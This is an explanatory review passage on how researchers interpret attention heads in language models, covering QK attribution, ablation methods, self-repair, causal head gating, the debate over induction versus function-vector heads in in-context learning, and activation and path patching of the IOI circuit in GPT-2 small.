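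Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads seemed to look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an "Aunt" feature with activation 2 is present at the last word:

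| Feature at "Sally" | Activation | Match with "Aunt" feature | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 3 | 1.0 | 2 × 3 × 1.0 = 6.0 |

"Sally" scores 8.0, while another name with only the first feature scores 2.0. After softmax, "Sally" gets over 99% of the attention that the two names share. But if the text also mentioned an Aunt Mary whose name scored 8.0, each aunt's name would get about half. The attribution for "Sally" would be the same in both cases. QK attribution explains a position's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

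They also changed the features to see whether the model relied on them. In one experiment, they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only as an input to the attention scores of chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, some heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature on it. Suppressing this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one shifted the model's answer. These experiments go beyond observation, though QK attribution suggested which features to change. Kamath and colleagues warned that they had labelled heads by their role on the prompt being studied, and generally didn't expect that to be a head's only role.

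### The same heads on ordinary text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues followed up on this warning in *HeadVis* (May 2026). Their tool, also called HeadVis, shows a head's attention on many examples of ordinary text, along with QK attributions and a similar breakdown of the head's output. They used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that earlier studies had labelled.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model breaks lines in text of fixed width. It describes a head that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also links the parts of words and years that the tokenizer splits. For instance, it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776".

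To check whether these were different behaviours, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which projects activations onto the few directions in which they vary most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for line breaks, words and years. Luger and colleagues use such plots to generate hypotheses rather than to test them, because activations can differ in ways that don't affect attention. Still, the clusters matched the attention patterns, and the three behaviours covered most of the examples.

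Even the description "links the parts of years" was too broad. When Luger and colleagues substituted years one at a time into a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way. The attributions for individual years had fitted a rule that covered all of those years, and neither browsing examples nor explaining them individually had revealed the cutoff.

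The other labelled head was the "answer selection" head from the multiple-choice study. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. That alone is weak evidence against the label, since such questions are rare in ordinary text. But the head was active in other settings, such as dialogue between two speakers and sentiment labelling. There it seemed to do something similar, attending to content that the model had marked as relevant and copying information from it when the model was about to produce matching content.

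This time the activations formed one continuous cloud. The features involved also differed between settings, so Luger and colleagues had to ask whether the head had one function or many similar ones. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and found that other features for relevant content ended up close to it, though these had been nearly unrelated in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general function, but they had looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest.

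Kamath and colleagues had found similarly general heads. The heads that attended from "yellow" to "banana" when the model checked whether a banana is yellow also responded differently to right and wrong sums.

The last head that Luger and colleagues studied had no previous label. It often attended between places, people and teams, but the pattern looked odd. For example, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. They guessed that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. To test this, they built 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The rate expected by chance is about 20%.

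The head's weights supported the guess. Luger and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. Applying the head's query and key matrices changed this to −0.47, while the similarity between countries and cities elsewhere was close to zero.

The pattern was less consistent in ordinary text, where some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places and others involved places from the same region. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with weight 0.87. QK attribution showed a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, as expected. But for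 the other 51 African countries that Luger and colleagues tried, the median weight was only 0.27, so the difference in country can't fully explain the 0.87. They regard avoiding matching places as only part of what the head does with places.

### What a label covers

A head's label can be accurate on the task that produced it but misleading elsewhere. The label "measures line width" describes one of at least three uses of a head, while "selects the answer" probably describes a special case of a broader function. In new kinds of text, a head with one broad function should perform the same operation on different content, but a head with several functions may do something unrelated.

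Researchers labelled head 9.9 in GPT-2 small "copies the remaining name" after studying sentences with two names. Copying names could be a special case of copying whatever is relevant, or one of several jobs the head does. Even clear attention patterns on those sentences can't rule out either possibility. Common measures of a head's function can also be too narrow. Luger and colleagues found heads that behave like induction heads but match by rhyme or meaning rather than identical tokens. One of them attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies it. The usual induction score misses this behaviour because it only counts matches between identical tokens.

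Luger and colleagues point out that a head with several functions can write different kinds of information in different directions, which later layers can distinguish. A single neuron in a feed-forward block writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. A head's multiple functions are still a problem for researchers, because removing the line-width head to study line breaking also removes whatever it does for split words and years.

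Observation is a good way to find such extra uses before anyone intervenes, and to come up with prompts like the sentences about cities. Those sentences show where the head attends, but not whether the model's answers depend on it. Even directly measuring what a head adds to the output doesn't settle that. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 and a head's own term accounts for 1.5 of it. If removing the head would make later heads add another 1.5, the model would give the same answer without it, and no recording of the intact model would reveal this.

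## Removing heads, and the dispute over in-context learning

To test whether a model's answers depend on a head, researchers can ablate the head and run the model again. If the logit difference on the Mary and John sentence fell from 3.0 to 1.5 without head 9.9, this would be evidence that the model uses the head. But researchers have to replace the head's output with something, and the rest of the network may react to the change. Both problems matter in a dispute over which heads allow language models to learn from their prompts.

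### What to put in a head's place

On a prompt $x$, a head adds some vector $h(x)$ to the residual stream. There are three common ways to ablate it:

$$\text{zero: } h(x) \to 0 \qquad \text{mean: } h(x) \to \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} h(x') \qquad \text{resample: } h(x) \to h(x')$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts that the researcher chooses, and $x'$ is another prompt.

Zero ablation compares the intact model with one in which the head adds nothing. Kadem and Zheng trace its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues (2019), who found that most of the 144 heads in BERT, an older language model, made little difference when removed one at a time. But heads rarely output zero in normal use. During training, later layers adapt to whatever a head usually adds, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Removing that part can disrupt those layers even if the head carries no information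 about the current prompt. For example, Olsson and colleagues point out that ablating a head can shift the inputs to a feed-forward block enough to break some of its neurons.

Mean ablation keeps the average part of a head's output and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. Resample ablation replaces the output with one the head really produces on a different prompt. This replacement can be misleading rather than just uninformative. For example, an output taken from a sentence about Anna and Tom might promote "Anna".

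The choice can change which head looks responsible. Suppose a prompt gives examples of opposites and then asks for the opposite of "up". Head A adds the same vector on every such prompt, one that favours opposites in general, while head B adds information about the word "up". With invented numbers, ablating each head might lower the logit difference between "down" and "up" by these amounts:

| Replacement for the head's output | Head A | Head B |
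|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average over prompts about opposites | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average over prompts for many tasks | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Output on an English–French prompt | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation makes head A look more important. Replacing its output with an average over prompts about opposites makes it look useless, because head A already adds exactly that average. Replacing its output with the one from the English–French prompt does more harm than removing the head, because that output favours translating "up".

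Different ways of removing heads can also have opposite effects on accuracy in real models. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts with four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Wang identified a group of heads that supported the right label. In one family of rules, the label depended on whether the sum of the digits was divisible by a certain number. Setting the group's outputs to zero lowered accuracy on these rules, but replacing them with their averages over the task raised it. Both methods lowered the average log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one. Accuracy can rise while this average falls because accuracy depends only on which label is more probable, not on how much more probable it is.

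Researchers can also remove only some of a head's effects. Olsson and colleagues ran a model once to record all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the attention patterns fixed to the recorded ones. This changes what information later heads move, but not where they attend. Induction heads usually depend on an earlier head to find the right position. If the earlier head did nothing else, fixing the patterns would completely hide its contribution, which ordinary zero ablation would reveal.

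"Mean ablation" can refer to different interventions. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) applies it to a head's attention scores instead of its output. If every position gets the same average score, the head spreads its attention evenly and still adds information from the current prompt, which mean ablation of the output would remove.

### Compensation

When one component stops working, others may make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how much each attention layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

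For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. On average, the model compensated only partially. It had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so practice at coping with missing parts can't explain the effect.

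Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads. If a head directly contributes $d$ to the logit difference, and ablating it lowers the logit difference by $f$, then the rest of the model has made up for

$$r = d - f$$

A head with $d = 1.5$ and $f = 0.4$ looks minor in an ablation experiment, although it supplied half of the intact model's lead of 3.0. Removing it lowers the lead by only 0.4 because changes elsewhere in the model make up the other 1.1. Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and, for each head, looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated when the head was removed.

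This was true even of heads in the last layer, whose output passes through the final layer normalisation but reaches no other head or feed-forward block. The normalisation rescales the residual stream, so removing a large vector from the stream gives everything left in it more weight. Compensation can therefore come partly from this rescaling, without another head taking over the removed head's function.

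The study that introduced the IOI task found "backup name movers" in GPT-2 small. These heads start copying the right name when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy it, such as head 9.9. A small effect from ablating head 9.9 would therefore not show that the intact model does not use it, and a small effect from ablating a backup head would not show that the backup is useless. Researchers can check for this compensation by ablating the heads together, and by measuring how the direct contributions of later heads change after an ablation.

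We should therefore distinguish between a model using a head and needing it. If the logit difference falls a lot after an ablation, the model needed something about the head's usual output, though perhaps only the part that is the same for every input. If the difference barely falls, the head may be unused, or the model may have compensated.

Groups of heads can also look unimportant because their members work against each other. Wang found heads that supported the right label, called writers, and others that suppressed it, called cancellers. Setting their outputs to zero changed the log-probability of the right label, relative to the wrong one, by these amounts:

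| Model and rules | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, comparing digits | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

Removing only the cancellers in Pythia-410M raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, but someone who ablated both groups might wrongly conclude that the heads had nothing to do with the task. The labels also depend on the task. One group that Wang had identified as cancellers on digit rules supported the right answers when the model had to give opposites.

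### Several sets of heads for one task

Ablating heads one at a time can't reveal all the ways in which they combine, and there are far too many combinations to test individually. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, addressed this by giving every head $h$ a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its output. A gate of 0 removes the head and a gate of 1 leaves it alone. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find the gates $G$ that minimise

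$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

where $y$ is the right continuation of prompt $x$. The first term rewards good predictions. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates under both kinds of pressure because a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The head might help, or it might make no difference.

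| Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Facilitating |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Interfering |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Irrelevant |

They did this for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, starting from ten random seeds for each task. As a check, they switched heads off in order of their scores, and performance changed as the labels predicted. But the seeds often led to different sets of heads. For the 3-billion-parameter base model, the share of heads labelled facilitating was:

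| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Common sense | 4.5% | 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 24.6% | 75.1% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads with little overlap, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's contribution depends on which others are active. The figures in the right-hand column would rise with more runs, so they probably overstate how many heads matter. As with the two IOI subnetworks in GPT-2, a set that succeeds while other heads are suppressed may not be the one the intact model relies on. Still, if a researcher had run the method once and reported the result as "the heads for syntax", most of the heads listed would have been missing from at least one other run.

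Nam and colleagues also searched for gates that would stop a model from inferring a task from examples but still let it follow written instructions for the same task. They fitted the gates on five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions often stayed close to normal, though it fell from 98% to 21% when the task was turning singular nouns into plurals. The results suggest that some heads help the model infer the task, and that it can do without them if the prompt states the task.

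### Two explanations of in-context learning

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to make better predictions, without any change to the model's weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. If $L_k$ is the average loss at the $k$th token, meaning the negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual token, their measure amounts to

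$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

They found that $D$ rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, in every model with more than one layer. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$). Induction heads, which copy what followed the current token the last time it appeared, formed during the same period.

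Ablation supported a causal link. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of $D$ seemed to come from induction heads. But Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in models with up to six layers, while their largest model had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. For the large models, they relied on correlations and argued that the mechanism was probably the same because the measurements looked much the same at every size. They called their case preliminary and indirect.

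Olsson and colleagues also had reason to think that induction heads could do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied repeated random tokens, as an induction head should. They also gave the model lists with lines like "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was a fruit or an animal. At the colon, the same head put about 65% of its attention on the numbers of earlier lines in the same category. This looks like learning a task from examples, although they didn't ablate the head to see whether the model's answers depended on it.

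Others use "in-context learning" specifically for learning a task from a few examples, also called few-shot learning. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, up:", a model should answer "down". In 2023 Todd and colleagues proposed that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they called a function vector. They averaged each of these heads' outputs over prompts about opposites, then added the averages together. Inserting the result into a different prompt could make a model produce opposites without any examples. Function vectors later became a useful positive control for transfer experiments because they can carry a task into a new prompt.

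Induction heads still seemed important for few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the small share of heads with the highest induction scores, and the benefit of examples fell by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Researchers now credited two kinds of head with in-context learning, both on the basis of interventions.

### Comparing induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

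To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. A head's induction score adds up the attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$S_I(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a^h(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this over 1,000 sequences and normalised it to lie between 0 and 1. The score depends only on where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. They noticed a few heads in larger models that attended in the right way but failed this copying test. Yin and Steinhardt's score would count these as induction heads.

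The function-vector score, which follows Todd and colleagues, is itself based on an intervention. For a task $t$, let $\bar h^t$ be the head's average output on prompts with correct examples. Let $\tilde p$ be a prompt in which someone has shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short". The score is how much inserting the average raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

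$$S_{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If the probability of "down" rises from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. For each task, Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 100 prompts, each with ten examples.

They treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the representative induction and function-vector heads, which is about 20 of each in a model with 1,024 heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were at a similar percentile for function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that help to represent the task.

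To separate induction heads from function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation "with exclusion", in which they removed heads of one type but kept any that ranked in the top 2% for the other. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and its top two function-vector heads are heads 2 and 5. If the induction ranking starts with heads 1, 2, 3 and 4, ablating three induction heads would ordinarily mean removing heads 1, 2 and 3. With exclusion, it means removing heads 1, 3 and 4, because head 2 is one of the top function-vector heads.

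Yin and Steinhardt replaced between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with their average outputs and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Eleven of the tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection of 37, and Yin and Steinhardt used the other 26 to find function-vector heads. They added eight more tasks, four of them variations on existing tasks and four that required linking pieces of information within the prompt. They also measured $D$, which they renamed the token-loss difference, on 10,000 texts.

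Without exclusion, removing either kind of head hurt few-shot accuracy, but removing function-vector heads hurt it more. With exclusion, the results separated:

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads, keeping the top induction heads | Large drop, especially in larger models | Smaller effect than removing induction heads, in models above 345 million parameters |
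| Induction heads, keeping the top function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect, but with a lead that narrows as models grow |

Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, while the token-loss difference in the larger models depended more on induction heads. The few-shot result also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head chosen at random. Much of the effect that earlier studies had attributed to induction heads seems to have come from heads that scored highly as both induction and function-vector heads.

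The experiment could still have found a large effect with the function-vector heads excluded, though in the larger models it didn't. The function-vector score does select heads that help with few-shot tasks, so protecting those heads should leave mostly unhelpful ones to remove. But the score is based on a head's average output over many prompts, so it reflects only what the head contributes throughout a task. A head that helped by copying a particular word from the current prompt would probably score low, and could still be among the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed.

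The choice of tasks is a greater limitation. In a prompt about opposites, the right answer may not appear in the examples, so a head that copies earlier tokens often can't supply it. Induction heads might matter more in a set of tasks where most answers are already in the prompt.

Explanations based on the two kinds of head can also be compatible. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that is given sums with answers one too high and learns to add one to its own answers. The heads involved form a structure similar to an induction circuit, but they pass on the function "+1" instead of a token, with each head supplying a different part of the function. Asking whether induction or function vectors are responsible would be misleading in this case.

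### Why the measures disagree

Subtracting one loss from another hides any damage that is equal at both positions. If an ablation raises the loss by $\Delta_{50}$ at the 50th token and $\Delta_{500}$ at the 500th, the token-loss difference changes by $\Delta_{50} - \Delta_{500}$. For example:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
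|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

In this invented case, removing function-vector heads does more damage at both positions, but only removing induction heads changes the measure.

Something like this happens in real models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design and plotted the damage at each position. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads mattered more even for late tokens, but the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. That difference is therefore not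 a reliable guide to which heads matter most for predicting late tokens.

Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads increased their measure of in-context learning. They suggested that a model can score higher on this measure because its ordinary predictions have become worse, which leaves more tokens for which the context can help.

The measure also hid the effect of model size. After its early jump, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in all models, from those with two layers to the one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which lowers $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ by similar amounts. Olsson and colleagues took the constant difference as a sign that the mechanism was the same at every size. Yin and Steinhardt found that reliance did change with size for few-shot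 learning. In their 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on accuracy, while in the larger models removing function-vector heads had a far greater effect. An ablation study limited to small models would have missed this change even if it had measured few-shot accuracy.

The dispute arose largely because researchers used "in-context learning" for two behaviours. One is the lower loss late in a text, and there is good causal evidence that induction heads account for this in small models. The other is learning a task from examples, and there is little evidence from the larger models that induction heads enable this.

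Induction heads may still be important for developing few-shot learning during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many of them had started with high induction scores that later declined, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They conjecture that learning induction helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the same heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. They think this fits less well, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurts few-shot accuracy. Ablating heads in a trained model can't show whether it needed induction heads to develop few-shot learning. Researchers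 would have to suppress induction heads during training to test that.

Kapl and colleagues found that how a model acquires its layers also affects which heads it relies on. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order: an ordinary one, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads and the token-loss difference more on induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But removing a larger share of the induction heads reduced both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

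They partly traced the origins of the grown model's induction heads. The 12 strongest descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from just two. Copies of a head may well substitute for one another, so ablating them individually could understate how much the model relies on them as a group.

### More induction heads, more reliance?

If models used induction heads to learn from examples, training that strengthens these heads might improve few-shot learning and make the models depend on them more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained only on natural text. The others were also trained on snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse order, or in one of the two at random. The probability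 of inserting a snippet before a text fell steadily from 50% to zero. All models of a given size were trained for the same number of steps with the same amount of computation.

At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. In the 0.13-billion-parameter models, five of the top-scoring heads had positive induction scores with snippets mixed in, compared with three for natural text alone. At 0.5 billion parameters, eight did with snippets and seven without. Few-shot performance didn't consistently improve. On standard benchmarks, the models were about equal at every size. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, they were comparable at the smaller sizes, but the largest model did clearly better with natural text alone.

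Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which in models this small means one head per layer. The changes in few-shot performance on the 19 tasks, relative to each intact model, were as follows, with the effect of removing the same number of random heads in brackets:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
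| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With forward snippets | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With mixed snippets | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

The models trained only on natural text had the largest drop at every size, so at the smaller sizes, a few more induction heads didn't mean more reliance on them. The largest natural-text model, however, had both more top-scoring heads with positive induction scores than the model trained on forward snippets (12 compared with six) and a larger drop, so the results don't establish that more induction heads mean less reliance either. The measurements are also noisy. Removing random heads improved one model's performance by 17%, so the difference between −22.6% and −19.2% means little.

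Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets led the models to form several induction heads that could stand in for one another, while natural text led them to depend on fewer. Removing more than one head per layer could test this, since it would eventually remove the backup heads too. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, so the groups differed in more than copying practice. And because Sabry and Belz didn't protect function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, some of the drops may come from heads that do both.

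## Replacing activations to find a circuit

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head, but not what information the head supplies or which later components use it. To find out, researchers replace activations with ones from a carefully chosen second prompt. By doing this many times, they can trace how heads interact and propose a circuit.

### Activation patching on a pair of prompts

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ only in the detail under study. For the IOI task, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used pairs like this:

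- Clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to"

In the corrupted prompt, neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs twice, so the model finds them about equally likely. To patch head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a researcher would take these steps (the numbers are invented):

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", say 3.0.
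2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, where the logit difference is 0.2, and save the output of head 9.9 at the final "to".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the output of head 9.9 at "to" with the saved one. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure the logit difference again. If it is now 1.8, the patch has lowered it by 1.2, out of the 2.8 that separates the two prompts.

Much of what the model computes is the same for both prompts, such as that the text is English and that a name should come next. Patching a head that computes only this shared information changes nothing, so the method isolates the heads that respond to the repeated name. But a head that makes the model predict a name would look irrelevant, even though the model couldn't complete the sentence properly without it. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which heads the experiment can detect.

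Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run. The two directions can give different results when heads A and B both carry useful information:

| How the model uses A and B | Corrupting A in the clean run | Restoring A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Destroys the right answer | Doesn't restore it |
| Either is enough | Has no effect | Restores it |

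Corrupting a head tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient by itself. Patching in only one direction could therefore miss heads that the other direction would find.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input to every later component, so its effect can reach the answer by many routes. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure one route at a time. They used corrupted prompts in which three unrelated names replace the original ones, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". To find out whether head 8.6 influences where head 9.9 attends, for example, they would do the following:

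1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the clean prompt again with head 8.6 set to its corrupted output and every other head held at its clean output. Let the feed-forward blocks recompute.
3. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, give head 9.9 the saved query, and let everything after it compute normally.
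5. Measure how far the logit difference has changed.

The other heads are fixed in the second step, so head 8.6 can affect the query only directly or through feed-forward blocks. A large change is therefore evidence that these two heads are connected, which ordinary patching can't establish.

### How Wang and colleagues found 26 heads

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. They first looked for heads whose output at the final position directly affected the logit difference. Corrupting the direct contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference substantially, and corrupting those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

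Wang and colleagues then tested what the first three heads did. On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test copying, they took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens in the result. The name was there more than 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Together with the path patching, these results supported all three parts of the claim about head 9.9: where it attends, what it writes, and that the answer depends on it.

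Next they searched for heads that affected the name movers' queries, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The full circuit has seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record the first "John" at the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
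| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass this signal to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over copying after ablation of the name movers |

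The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the repeated name. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether these heads tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid a position in the sentence. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names, with the first two names swapped, or both. This gave the following average logit differences:

| Information about the name | Right position | Position of the other name |
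|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Giving the heads the wrong position made the model prefer the wrong name, but giving them the wrong name did not. GPT-2 small therefore discards the repeated name largely by marking where it first occurred. Neither the strategy "remove duplicated names" nor a list of the heads involved would show this.

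The evidence is weaker for some groups of heads than for others. Wang and colleagues didn't use the weights to check that duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions, or work out how induction heads produce a position signal instead of their usual copying. They selected the backup heads with an arbitrary threshold, and these heads behave in different ways. For example, head 11.2 attends more to "John" than to "Mary" and copies "John". They also left every feed-forward block in place, so the "26-head circuit" includes all of these blocks as well as the heads. The model could do the task without any single block other than the first, but not with all the later blocks removed together.

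### Faithfulness

To test whether a circuit accounts for a model's performance, researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They did the same for heads in the circuit at positions where the circuit doesn't include them. The mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

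This percentage can be misleading if the model has a positive logit difference even with an empty circuit. Later work therefore often uses a normalised score. If $m$ is the average logit difference or another measure of performance, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, then

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the proposed circuit 2.9. Then $F = (2.9 - 0.5)/(3.5 - 0.5) = 0.8$. An $F$ of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model on average. $F$ can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that lower the full model's score. If the circuit scored 4.1, $F$ would be 1.2.

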